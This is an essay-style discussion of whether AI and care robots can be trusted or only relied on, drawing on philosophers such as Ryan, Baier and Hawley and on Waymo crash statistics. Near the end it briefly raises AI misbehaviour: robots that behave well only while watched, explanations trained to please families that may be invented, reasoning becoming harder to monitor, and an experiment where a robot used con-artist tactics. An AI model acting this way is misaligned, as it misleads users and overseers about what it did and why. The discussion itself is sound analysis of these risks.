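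The strength of this argument depends on how much more often careless robots miss doses than careful ones. If they missed only twice as many, one missed dose would raise the probability that the robot is careless from 50 to 67 per cent. The argument also stops working once she can read a reliable log. If the log shows that the robot had good reason to expect the old man to wake in time, the missed dose adds very little to what she knows about how it makes decisions.

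Continuing to condemn the decision at that point would look like a bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a well-known error that Stedtler and Leventi mention when discussing blame. The daughter may feel that the robot should have known her father would sleep until four, though nobody could have known this at two. Condemning a nurse for the same decision would be the same mistake.

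The story about Jarvis is a good test for this kind of bias because it stated what information the robot had, and the weather determined the rest. Participants could learn nothing more about the quality of the robot's decision from the neighbours' illness. The outcome made little difference, which suggests that people can disregard a machine's results when they are told what information it had. The finding doesn't show how people judge a machine without being told this, when relying on results makes the most sense.

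Researchers could describe a missed dose to participants and give only some of them the robot's log. If the outcome affected only the judgments of those without the log, people would be using it sensibly, as a substitute for missing information. If it affected both groups equally, its influence would be hard to defend.

Even with a log, a machine's results also deserve attention because the same software may be running in thousands of homes, and a fault that harmed one patient could soon harm others. This justifies an investigation after every serious accident, but not a verdict before it is finished. A manufacturer that expects to be judged on results alone has an incentive to avoid whichever errors families notice. If families complain about missed doses but not about interrupted sleep, the easiest solution is a robot that wakes every patient at two, including those who would have woken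 by themselves.

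## Can a robot be trusted, or only relied on?

If a care robot has looked after an elderly man for a year, his daughter may know how often it misses a dose of his medicine and have good reason to leave him with it overnight. Philosophers disagree about whether she could also be right to trust it, or whether people can sensibly do no more than rely on it.

The dispute has reached public policy. In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which apply the word to both the technology and the people behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that this is a mistake because AI isn't the kind of thing anyone can trust. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the expert group, called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", according to *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023).

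These critics think it makes no sense to ask whether a robot is trustworthy, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. They don't mean that robots are untrustworthy in the way a swindler is, because the question does make sense when asked about him.

### What trust adds to reliance

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call what trust adds to reliance the "extra factor". Whatever this factor is, people can trust a robot by mistake. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without a medical qualification. Her patients probably trusted her, but she did not deserve their trust. The dispute about robots is mainly over whether trust in one could ever be well placed.

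For Baier, good will distinguishes trust from mere reliance. She defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. To be trusted, the care robot would have to be able both to wish the old man well and to fail to do so. It seems not to meet this requirement, unless good will can take a form that a machine could have.

Richard Holton objected that people can rely on someone's good will without trusting them. A confidence trickster relies on a widow's generosity to get a loan from her, but he doesn't trust her. Holton proposed that trusting someone means relying on them with a readiness to feel betrayed if they fail. By this definition, the daughter trusts the robot if she would feel betrayed, and not just annoyed, when it left her father in pain. In a passage that *Trusting social robots* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes, Holton assumed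 that a machine's failure would only disappoint us. Some people may feel betrayed by a machine, but whether that feeling would be justified is a separate question.

Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment. In her view, trusting someone to do something means relying on them to do it and believing that they have committed to it, whatever their motives. A customer who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is reliable, but she has made no commitment to come, so the owner can't call her untrustworthy when she stays at home. A robot needs less to be trusted on Hawley's account than on Baier's, since it doesn't have to care about anyone. But it must be able to take on a commitment, and displaying "I will wake him at two" on a screen is probably not enough.

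C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. Zanotti and colleagues compare his view to an account of medical AI in which a doctor at first relies on a system while still judging it, and comes to trust it when she relies on it without checking. People can clearly trust robots in this sense, as they can trust a staircase. The daughter might trust the robot this way once she stops reading its log every morning. But if she stopped because she was exhausted, we would hardly say she had come to trust it.

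### Ryan's argument

Ryan lists five features of trust between people: confidence that the other will do something, belief in their competence, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motives. He accepts that AI can meet the first three conditions. Passengers can be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, believe that it drives well, and be hurt if it doesn't. AI fails the last two, and his reasons amount to the following argument:

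1. We can properly trust only what could betray us.
2. Nothing could betray us unless it could have good will towards us, or commitments that we could blame it for breaking.
3. AI systems can't have good will, because they feel nothing.
4. We can't properly blame AI systems for breaking commitments, because they aren't morally responsible for what they do.
5. Therefore, we can rely on AI systems but can't properly trust them.

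Ryan restricts his argument to "narrow" AI, systems built for limited tasks. Today's chatbots do a much wider range of tasks, but this makes little difference to his argument, which depends on feeling and responsibility. His conclusion follows from his premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

### Must trust allow for betrayal?

To support the first premise, Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female employees well, but only because he fears the law. The women know this, so they rely on him without trusting him. If he treated them badly, he would disappoint them but not betray them. Theories that treat trust as only a rational prediction of what someone will do imply that the women can trust him, so Ryan concludes that these theories describe reliance rather than trust.

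The example is convincing about people. The women withhold their trust because their employer ought to respect them and doesn't. A robot that respects no one isn't failing in the same way, so it is less obvious that we should hold its lack of a motive against it.

Ryan also says that his five features come in degrees and that an attitude must have "many" of them to count as trust. By his count, AI can meet three of the five, so he needs a further reason why the other two are necessary. His main reason is that reliance would otherwise count as trust. This will not persuade someone who thinks that trust in machines is a kind of reliance.

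### Feeling betrayed by a machine

The fact that some people feel betrayed by a machine doesn't refute the claim that machines can't betray us. Jonathan Tallant, whom Sweeney discusses, describes a five-year-old called Wiley whose sister tricks him into thinking that his blackboard is talking to him. When the blackboard lets him down, he blames and resents it. His feelings are real, and at his age the mistake is understandable, but the blackboard has done nothing to him. People can also be betrayed without feeling it, as when a man never learns of his wife's affair.

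Adults can feel let down by a machine and still doubt that the feeling is fair. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that will not drive through a red light when his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. He would feel let down, but he accepts that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program prevented it from doing anything else. Ryan regards this as a clear case of misplaced trust.

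However, the example doesn't isolate what the robot lacks. The robot refuses in order to protect its passengers, and a human chauffeur who refused for the same reason might not have betrayed anyone either. It also isn't enough to say that the robot could not have done otherwise. Some philosophers think the same is true of people, given their brains and circumstances, and that people still betray one another.

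A variation on the trust game could measure how people feel about the risk of betrayal. Participants would decide whether to hand over ten dollars in the hope of getting fifteen back, and state the lowest chance of success they would accept. A lottery would determine the result for some participants, a person for others, and a robot for the rest. Suppose they accepted a 50 per cent chance from the lottery but demanded 60 per cent from the person. The difference would suggest that people mind losing money more when someone chose to keep it than when they were unlucky. If they accepted 50 per cent from the robot as well, Holton would seem to be right that machines only disappoint us, rather than betray us.

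The experimenters would have to prevent participants from blaming a programmer. They could have the robot copy the choices of earlier human players, picked at random, and tell participants that nobody would receive the money it kept. But even if participants demanded 60 per cent from the robot too, this would show only that they expected to feel betrayed by it, as Wiley might expect to feel betrayed by his blackboard.

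### Good will without feelings

Ryan's third premise depends on what good will is. He uses Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy person is "directly and favourably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on her. He argues that a robot can't be moved in this way because it has no conscious feelings, so nothing it does matters to it.

Good will could also mean something less emotional. According to a consultancy's summary of his paper in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, Nicholas George Carroll distinguishes three meanings: having no ill will, having friendly feelings, and treating the fact that someone depends on you as a reason to act. The first applies only to something capable of ill will, since lacking it doesn't make a chair trustworthy. The second requires feelings. The third is the most promising for a robot.

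The care robot could be programmed to respond to people's dependence on it. It normally scores a late dose at −10 and a broken night at −3. Suppose that its designers change the first figure to −15 whenever the daughter tells the robot that she is counting on it. If there is a 75 per cent chance that her father will wake by himself in time, the expected utility of waiting is:

On an ordinary night: 0.25 × (−10) = −2.5

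When she is counting on it: 0.25 × (−15) = −3.75

Waking him has a utility of −3 in either case, so the robot lets him sleep on an ordinary night but wakes him when she has said she is counting on it. In one sense her dependence has moved the robot, since it would otherwise have let him sleep.

Ryan would reply that the designers have only added a number. This is a good reply if good will has to include caring, but then the argument depends entirely on the robot's lack of consciousness, and its behaviour is irrelevant. The example is also weak because the robot only gives a late dose more weight. A good nurse who knew that the daughter was counting on her would also wonder what exactly the daughter wanted, and might realise that she wanted her father rested more than the dose on time. A more capable machine could do better without feeling anything, so this weakness doesn't support Ryan's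 premise.

### Acting for the right reasons

A related objection is that a machine may do the right thing but can't do it for the right reason. We think less of a sexist employer who pays his staff fairly for the wrong reason. If a robot has no reasons of its own, its good behaviour might seem to deserve no more trust than his.

One thing wrong with the employer's motive is that it makes him unreliable. If the government repealed the law, he would treat the women worse, while a fair-minded employer wouldn't. A robot can be reliable in the way the fair-minded employer is. Engineers could change its circumstances one at a time, for example by letting it believe that nobody would read its log, and check that it still looked after its patient.

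But people want more than reliability. An employee could be certain that the law would never change and still mind that her employer thought her inferior. She wants him to treat her well because he respects her, and testing could never show that a robot respects anyone. However, a robot that can't respect people can't despise them either. The old man may miss being cared about, but he isn't insulted as the employee is, because the robot has no reasons of its own for how it treats him, while her employer has a bad one.

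Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, applies a similar standard to sources of information. He uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a science teacher who is secretly a creationist. She teaches evolution very well because her job requires it, but she doesn't believe it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, yet Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out. He concludes that a trustworthy informant has to believe what she says. Generative AI, he argues, is more like a thermometer than a liar in this respect, because it doesn't understand the sentences it produces and so can't believe them.

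Some pupils might instead admire a teacher who kept her religion out of the classroom, so the example may not persuade everyone. Pritchard acknowledges that his claim about understanding is also disputed, and it applies less clearly to the care robot, which uses a camera pointed at the tray to report that the pill is still there. If that is enough for a simple kind of belief, the robot can meet his condition. But he presents the condition as a minimum, so meeting it would not be enough to make the robot trustworthy.

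Ordinary trust may not require such close attention to motives. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, quote Simon Blackburn's remark that people often trust someone while knowing little about their psychology, as long as they suppose the person has "traits sufficient to get the job done". For example, a patient trusts the night nurse to turn him at three, though she may do it out of habit. Ryan can accept this, because the nurse could still care about the patient and be accountable to him if she forgot.

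### Who answers for the robot?

Ryan's fourth premise is that AI systems aren't morally responsible. He considers Andreas Matthias's argument that the makers of a learning machine may not be responsible either, because they can't fully control what it does. Ryan replies that somebody must be responsible, and that it would be absurd for a manufacturer to blame a self-driving car's independence for a crash caused by a fault in its software. He fears that companies will more easily make this excuse if people call the technology itself trustworthy.

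This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't prove that trusting a machine is impossible. A mother can trust a ten-year-old to feed the neighbours' cat and still be the one who apologises if it goes hungry. The example shows that responsibility comes in degrees, but even a child can understand that she has let someone down, and a robot doesn't seem able to.

In Philip Nickel's account, as described in Durán and Pozzi's survey, people trust an AI system when they give it discretion over some matter. They think it *ought* to do certain things, but its designers are responsible for making sure it does. The daughter can therefore think the robot should have woken her father and complain to the people who built it. Margit Sutrop thinks that in such cases we trust only the designers and developers. The daughter would complain to the same people on both views, but she trusts the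 robot itself only on Nickel's view.

Durán and Pozzi also describe philosophers who reject Ryan's premises more directly. These philosophers argue that AI systems have minimal agency and intention, and can therefore have commitments of their own. If they are right, the care robot might be able to break a commitment. It is less certain whether anyone could properly blame it, because something can have a plan without being able to understand blame.

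### Trust that grows out of a relationship

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that people often trust without first deciding to, whereas everything above assumes that they examine a robot and then decide whether to trust it. Young children don't assess their parents before trusting them, and adults often find that they already trust the people they live with. He suggests that people can likewise come to trust a robot by living with it.

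Sweeney thinks people will trust robots that seem to be "good players in the social game". A robot has to appear to have freedom and take part in social relationships, but the freedom and relationships don't have to be real. He finds support in a long-term study by de Graaf and colleagues of people over fifty who lived with a robot that looked like a large rabbit. One participant told the robot that she had little time to talk because her son was visiting. Others missed it when the study ended.

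Most of these remarks show attachment rather than trust. People can miss an old car that they never trusted to start. One participant's remark, "I only trusted it when it believed me", comes closer to describing trust, but it is a single remark. If Coeckelbergh is claiming only that people come to treat robots as trusted companions, the claim is plausible, but Ryan can accept it and reply that their trust is misplaced.

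Sweeney argues that when a colleague nods and remembers our troubles, we take this as evidence that she is willing to cooperate, and we are usually right. Engineers design social robots to behave the same way, but the robots' behaviour isn't evidence of any such attitude. If people assume it is, their trust is based on a mistake.

She solves this by denying that people make this assumption. Unlike Wiley, most owners of a social robot know that it is an object and willingly play along with the pretence. She therefore proposes that people think of such a robot as both a fictional character and a product. They can enjoy the character's company, but before trusting it they should judge independently whether the product is reliable. For instance, the old man might tell the friendly night nurse that he has been skipping meals, but only after his daughter has found out where the product sends its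 recordings.

This works for people who know they are taking part in a fiction, but some users may not know. The robot seal PARO, one of Sweeney's examples, supports elderly people, particularly those with dementia. A patient who believes the seal is alive and fond of him is in much the same position as Wiley. He can't judge the product separately from the character, so somebody else has to do it for him.

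### What a care robot is for

Simion and Kelp reject the idea that trustworthiness requires a particular psychology. They argue that it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer may be yes or no even if we are certain the car has no good will. In their view, an account that makes the question meaningless is modelled too closely on human beings.

Hawley's account might work better for machines. A machine can't make promises, but perhaps its design commits it to certain things. The design may be bad, though. Suppose a program for diagnosing cancer can't recognise the most common tumours because its designers left them out. It does everything its design requires, so it breaks no commitment, yet nobody would call it as trustworthy as a program that recognises them.

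Simion and Kelp point out that a kind of machine has no design plan of its own, so a cancer-diagnosing program can't be committed to finding ordinary tumours simply because of the kind of program it is. Hawley's account also implies that one can remain trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that never agreed to take anyone anywhere would break no commitments, but it would be odd to call it trustworthy.

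On one account, someone or something is trustworthy in some matter to the extent that it has a strong disposition to fulfil its obligations in that matter. People have obligations for many reasons, but machines have them because of their functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, and it beats as it should when it does this in the normal way. Similarly, a program for diagnosing cancer ought to find ordinary tumours because that is part of what such programs are for, regardless of what its designers wrote down.

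Trustworthiness then varies both in how many obligations something is disposed to fulfil and in how strongly it is disposed to fulfil each one. How much is enough to count as trustworthy depends on the conversation. The daughter might correctly call the robot trustworthy when discussing pills with the pharmacist, and correctly deny that it is when talking to a physiotherapist about falls.

Simion and Kelp's account explains how a machine can be trustworthy without good will, but it seems to make a good washing machine trustworthy too, since a washing machine also has a function and can malfunction. They could accept this, since people do say such things. They would have more difficulty with betrayal. If trust can be betrayed, and a robot is a proper object of trust, the robot should be able to betray us. They can avoid this conclusion by giving up the link between trust and betrayal, but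 then they are no longer talking about what Ryan says machines lack.

A robot's function may also conflict with the interests of the person who depends on it. If a company builds a care robot to record patients' conversations for an insurer, and the robot always does so, it fulfils an obligation that comes from its function. To explain why patients shouldn't trust it, Simion and Kelp would need to add that the robot also has the function of caring for patients, and that the obligation to care for them takes priority.

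### One word for two kinds of trust

Zanotti and colleagues accept that today's AI has no motives, will or moral obligations. They still want to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI", because they think trust in people and trust in AI are distinct notions with a common core. If so, Ryan's premises apply only to trust in people.

Zanotti and colleagues also reject the simpler view that a trustworthy system is just one that performs well, because it leaves no difference between trustworthy and reliable AI. They want "trustworthy" to cover the ethical aspects of how people design and use a system. For example, two care robots might each understand 95 per cent of what patients say, but one makes its mistakes evenly across patients while the other makes almost all of them with patients who have a foreign accent. The robots are equally reliable on average, but on this account they could differ in trustworthiness.

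We could describe the same difference by calling the second robot unfair, so the word "trustworthy" may add only confusion. Ryan thinks it encourages people to see human qualities in machines. Zanotti and colleagues take this danger seriously but regard it as largely psychological. If so, researchers could test for it by describing the same robot to one group as "trustworthy" and to another as "reliable and fair", then asking both groups whether the robot cares about its patients and who is responsible when it fails. If the answers were the same, Ryan's practical objection would be much weaker.

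In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) treats trust as a quantity that belongs to reliance, not as reliance plus an extra factor. He writes that "whenever there is reliance, there is also trust", and the amount of trust depends on what someone gains by relying on a system and how much effort they spend monitoring it. If the robot saves the daughter an hour every night but she spends forty minutes checking its log, she gains twenty minutes. If she later needs only five minutes to check the log, she gains fifty-five, and in Ferrario's sense she trusts the robot more.

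Ferrario allows that people sometimes stop checking without good reason. He says that reliance should also be appropriate, and that people who rely heavily on a system should do so because of its actual qualities. A daughter who skips the log because the robot has a soothing voice might spend the same five minutes, but her trust wouldn't be calibrated to how well the robot works.

Researchers can measure Ferrario's kind of trust, whereas good will is hard to measure. But he separates this trust completely from good will and moral qualities, and suggests that trust may eventually have to "pass the torch to reliance". Ryan could agree with nearly everything Ferrario says about how people should use AI. They disagree about whether to call the result trust, and Ferrario doesn't expect his proposal to settle this.

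### Reliance needs more than a good record

If people can only rely on robots, it still matters what makes reliance sensible. Pritchard argues that a high success rate isn't enough, even for an object such as a parachute. A parachute might open 99 per cent of the time but, because of a design flaw, come close to failing every time. He calls its success unsafe, meaning that it could easily have failed, and says a skydiver shouldn't trust it. He thinks generative AI has the same defect as a source of information, however often it is right.

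The distinction matters more when conditions change than it does for the skydiver, who has a 99 per cent chance of survival either way. Suppose that two care robots each drop one pill in a hundred. One does so only when its battery is almost flat, while the other has a weak grip and comes close to dropping every pill. If the pharmacy switches to a slightly smoother tablet, the first robot will carry on as before, but the second may start dropping half of them. The family could not have predicted this difference from the robots' past records.

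### Should anyone build a robot that could betray?

Ryan's argument leaves open whether engineers might one day build a machine with real feelings and commitments. According to OwnYourAI's summary of his paper, Carroll argues that they shouldn't. Even very kind people occasionally fail to act kindly. If a robot nanny that was fond of a child turned on her one morning, the child would be betrayed as well as injured, whereas a malfunction in a merely reliable nanny could only injure her. Since we can choose which kind to build, we should build the kind that can hurt us in fewer ways.

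The argument assumes that good will wouldn't make the robot much better at its job. Suppose that a merely reliable robot fails badly on two nights in a thousand, while a caring one fails on only one because it takes more notice when something is wrong. Score each failure as 10, and the additional hurt of betrayal as 5. The expected harm over a thousand nights is then:

Reliable robot: 2 × 10 = 20

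Caring robot: 1 × (10 + 5) = 15

With these figures, the caring robot is the better choice, even though it is the only one that can betray anyone. It would be the worse choice only if the betrayal hurt more than the failure itself. If both robots failed equally often, Carroll's argument would support choosing the reliable one, unless being cared about is valuable in its own right. People clearly think it is valuable in friendship, since they have friends despite the risk of betrayal.

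In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy argue that machines don't need good will to perform well. They hold that developing "morally trustworthy" AI would be unnecessary, and also unethical because it would encourage trust in something that can't deserve it. People who use a machine to make decisions need to know when to follow it, and the machine can help by evaluating the quality of its own information and reporting how reliable that information is. In the same way, a care robot could ring the daughter whenever it was unsure whether her father was asleep or unconscious, without being worried about him.

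A reliability score would provide some of what a caring robot was supposed to offer, but a robot that is right 98 per cent of the time on average may be much worse with an unusual patient, and its makers may have no record of similar cases to calculate a better figure from. A devoted nurse might notice that a patient was quieter than usual and sit with him, though no one had told her what to look for. How much of this a machine could do without caring is partly an engineering question, and the case for merely reliable robots gets stronger as engineers build machines that can do more of it.

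Carroll's argument applies differently to robots that only seem to care. If the care robot tells the old man it is fond of him and he believes it, he may feel betrayed when it leaves him on the floor and goes to recharge. He would be exposed to that hurt without getting the good will that might have made the risk worth taking.

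## What can trust rest on when a machine's intentions cannot be observed?

Whether the old man's daughter trusts his care robot or only relies on it, she can't see its intentions, so she can judge it by what it has done so far, the reasons it gives, who makes and runs it, and whether anyone independent has checked it. We judge strangers on similar grounds, but those grounds work rather differently with a machine.

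### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the robot has given the old man his medicine on time for 300 nights in a row. It may be perfect, or it may miss a dose now and then and have had a lucky year. If it misses a proportion *p* of doses, and one night doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* nights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

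Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 nights without a failure, the upper bound on the robot's failure rate is about 1 per cent, so the daughter still can't rule out three or four missed doses a year. The bound means that a robot with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95 per cent chance that this robot is at least that good.

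Fatal car crashes are so rare that applying the same rule to them requires enormous distances. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the engineer Philip Koopman uses one fatal crash per 100 million miles as a rough figure for American drivers. At that rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND paper, *Driving to safety*, gives a figure of about 275 million miles, which fits the same rule with a slightly higher human death rate. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites that paper's argument that side-by-side comparisons won't be enough and that we will need other measures.

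Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven nearly that far. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* counts two fatal crashes in 220 million miles, though neither victim was riding in the Waymo. The rule of three applies only to a record with no failures. With two, the upper bound is about 6.3/n, or 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The best single estimate is 0.9, slightly lower than Koopman's figure for human drivers, but the data can't rule out a rate nearly three times that figure.

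The answer also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. That rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, is as high as it is partly because a collision between two cars counts twice. Waymo's upper bound is above this rate too. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths, and Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles.

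### The driverless taxis' record

Crashes that injure someone are much more common than fatal ones, so researchers can compare them over shorter distances. Waymo's own latest comparison runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal regulators require, and takes human crashes from police records for the same areas. It raises the human figure to account for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used this method on the first 56.7 million miles.

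Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. They dealt with the reporting problem from the other end. Companies have to report even a scraped bumper, while people often keep quiet about much worse. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This left 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than for human drivers. The two studies also compared crashes that caused injuries:

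| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's comparison (to June 2026) | Teoh and colleagues (2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The rates in the first column are more than twice those in the second, but the percentages almost match. This is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. However, Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's own mileage figures and relied on the companies' descriptions of crashes, so a company that reported dishonestly could mislead both studies.

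The agreement is also weaker in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the reduction is about 76 per cent using Teoh and colleagues' rates. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. One reason is that Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets its taxis use. The taxis do better than human drivers in both studies, but the size of their advantage depends a good deal on where those humans were driving.

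Some of the advantage may also come from cars driving empty, since 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody inside who could be injured. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 per cent, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Critics object mainly to using average human drivers as the benchmark, rather than to the calculations. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. A report from the New York group Open Plans and a transport research programme instead compared Waymo with the city's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers. According to City Journal, Waymo still had fewer injury crashes, with 0.71 per million miles against 2.15. The report claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes causing death or serious injury, with three in 220 million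 miles against 16 in 1.75 billion. Three crashes are far too few to support this claim, and the report also said that the two rates might be the same.

A crash count also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions taxis that passed school buses, parked in bicycle lanes or blocked emergency vehicles. If a taxi delays an ambulance, a patient may die even though there was no collision.

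### New conditions

The rule of three assumes that future trials will be like past ones. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles to analyse. In November 2026, California regulators called the company's robotaxis an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its figures for surface streets could all be correct even if the regulators are right about freeways.

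A machine's good record in one kind of weather also may not hold in another. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio after floodwater on a road swept away one of its cars. Similarly, the daughter can infer little from the care robot's 300 good nights about what it will do in a power cut.

A record also can't show why a machine behaved well. Another hundred ordinary nights wouldn't reveal that a robot had learned only to empty the tray, or that it behaves well only while its makers are watching.

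### Following a robot that has already failed

A robot's bad record does not protect people who ignore it. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016) in which participants faced a realistic staged emergency. They tended strongly to follow a robot that had behaved faultily earlier, even though they could have followed emergency signs instead.

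The participants may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. Someone who hears an alarm has little time to think and may assume that the building's managers put a robot there because it knows the way out. A participant may also suspect that the emergency isn't real and that researchers wouldn't send anyone into danger.

An experiment by Salem and colleagues measured both what people thought of a robot and whether they did what it asked. Some of its requests were odd and involved damaging property or giving away information. Participants rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy when it behaved erratically, but they were just as willing to do what it asked. Their ratings alone would have suggested that they were sensibly cautious.

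Whether this was overtrust depends on the definition. Wagner and colleagues say that people overtrust a robot when they underestimate the chance that it will make a mistake, how serious a mistake would be, or both. Salem's participants may have judged the risk correctly and complied out of politeness, in which case they did not overtrust the robot by this definition. But if overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants, they overtrusted the robot whatever they believed.

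In a later experiment by Aroyo and others, a robot used the methods of confidence tricksters to get personal information out of participants and persuade them to gamble money. In another, a very humanlike robot with an air of authority got people to carry out morally dubious requests that broke rules they had been following.

Knowing the robot's failure rate may therefore not be enough for the daughter. She could read in the log that the robot sometimes confuses two kinds of pill and still hand her father whatever it brings at two in the morning. It would be safer if the robot didn't deliver pills it couldn't identify, since that wouldn't depend on anyone being suspicious while half asleep.

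### Signals and explanations

Part of what people want to know about a robot's intentions is simply what it is about to do. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that robots should make this clear through their movements as well as in words. They distinguish legible movement, which lets an onlooker work out the robot's goal, from predictable movement, which is what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

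Suppose the pills and the light switch are close together on the far wall. A robot that drives straight to the pills moves predictably, but the old man can't tell which one it is heading for until the last moment. If it curves out on the pills' side, away from the switch, it takes a slightly longer route but he knows at once where it is going. He can then tell it to stop if he doesn't want the pills.

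A robot's signal of what it is about to do can earn trust as a car's indicator does. Other drivers need to know that the car will turn, not why, and they find out within seconds whether the signal was accurate. If a robot has always switched on a small lamp before waking an old man, the lamp is good evidence that it is about to wake him, even if nothing inside the robot counts as an intention.

A robot's reasons are much harder to check. Suppose the robot says it let the old man sleep because his breathing suggested he would soon wake. If its designers wrote its planner by hand, the log can list the two utilities it compared to make the choice. If a language model writes the explanation afterwards, it may produce a reason that would merely sound sensible for a robot in that position. Mazzola and colleagues warn that such explanations can be convincing even when they are invented or fail to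 reflect the system's internal reasoning.

Training can make this worse. If the makers reward the robot for explanations that families rate as helpful, they teach it to give explanations that families like. Families will probably rate "I didn't want to disturb him" higher than "my microphone was blocked". Developers can sometimes also read a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

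Asking a robot for its reasons is also a somewhat circular way to find out whether it means well. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish trust in a robot's physical abilities from trust in what it tells us, and point out that the second depends partly on the source's intentions and integrity. Someone who suspects the robot of deceiving her has just as much reason to suspect its explanation.

She can avoid this circular reasoning by testing the explanation against what the robot does. If the robot says it waited because of her father's breathing, she could play it a recording of someone in deep sleep, which should make it wake him. If it still waits, either his breathing was not the real reason or the robot misjudged the recording. If it wakes him, the explanation has passed one test, though the robot may act for a different reason tomorrow.

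An explanation is therefore most useful as a prediction that someone can check. Mazzola and colleagues hope that clearer communication will help people trust robots only as much as they deserve, but their position paper didn't test this. They also accept that too much explanation can overwhelm people. The old man needs to hear "your pill is due", not a list of probabilities, though his daughter or an engineer may well want to see one.

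### Whose good will?

If the daughter can't judge the robot's motives, she may still be able to judge those of the people behind it, which sometimes matter more. In 2023, for example, a driverless taxi from General Motors' company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Federal regulators later settled with Cruise because the company had failed to report the crash fully.

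One sign of a company's good faith is what it discloses without being required to. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other operators do not, so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for those operators, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Publishing is only weak evidence of good faith, because a company with good figures benefits from showing them. But that also makes silence slightly suspicious, since a rival with equally good figures would have the same reason to publish. An operator might still withhold its figures because its fleet is too small for them to be meaningful.

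Good will among the engineers may not be enough either. Koopman worries that Waymo's parent company could press it to expand too quickly to justify further investment. A care robot's makers may be just as kind and under as much financial pressure. They also sell to a nursing company, which may want fewer staff at night, rather than to the patient who depends on the robot. As with the used-car salesman's manager, people have reason to think about who gives the orders. The good will of whoever can change the robot's priorities matters most, and the daughter may not know who that is.

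Remote operators steer some home robots that companies sell as autonomous. Suppose the care robot can't open a blister pack, so a woman in another city takes over its arm and watches the bedroom through its camera. She can really wish the old man well, but she can also be bored, or curious about what is in his drawers.

If an old man says that his robot was gentle tonight when a hidden operator was controlling it, he may be right about the gentleness but wrong to attribute it to the robot. Philosophers who deny that a machine can betray anyone would still accept that the operator, or a company that hid her from him, could betray him. The usual advice not to see a mind in the machine would be misleading here, because a human mind is controlling it.

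Hidden help also affects what a record shows. If an operator stepped in on 15 of the robot's 300 nights, the record reflects what the robot and the operator can do together. The daughter can't subtract those nights and apply the rule of three to the other 285, because the 15 were probably the hardest. If the company later halves the number of operators, the robot may start to fail even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

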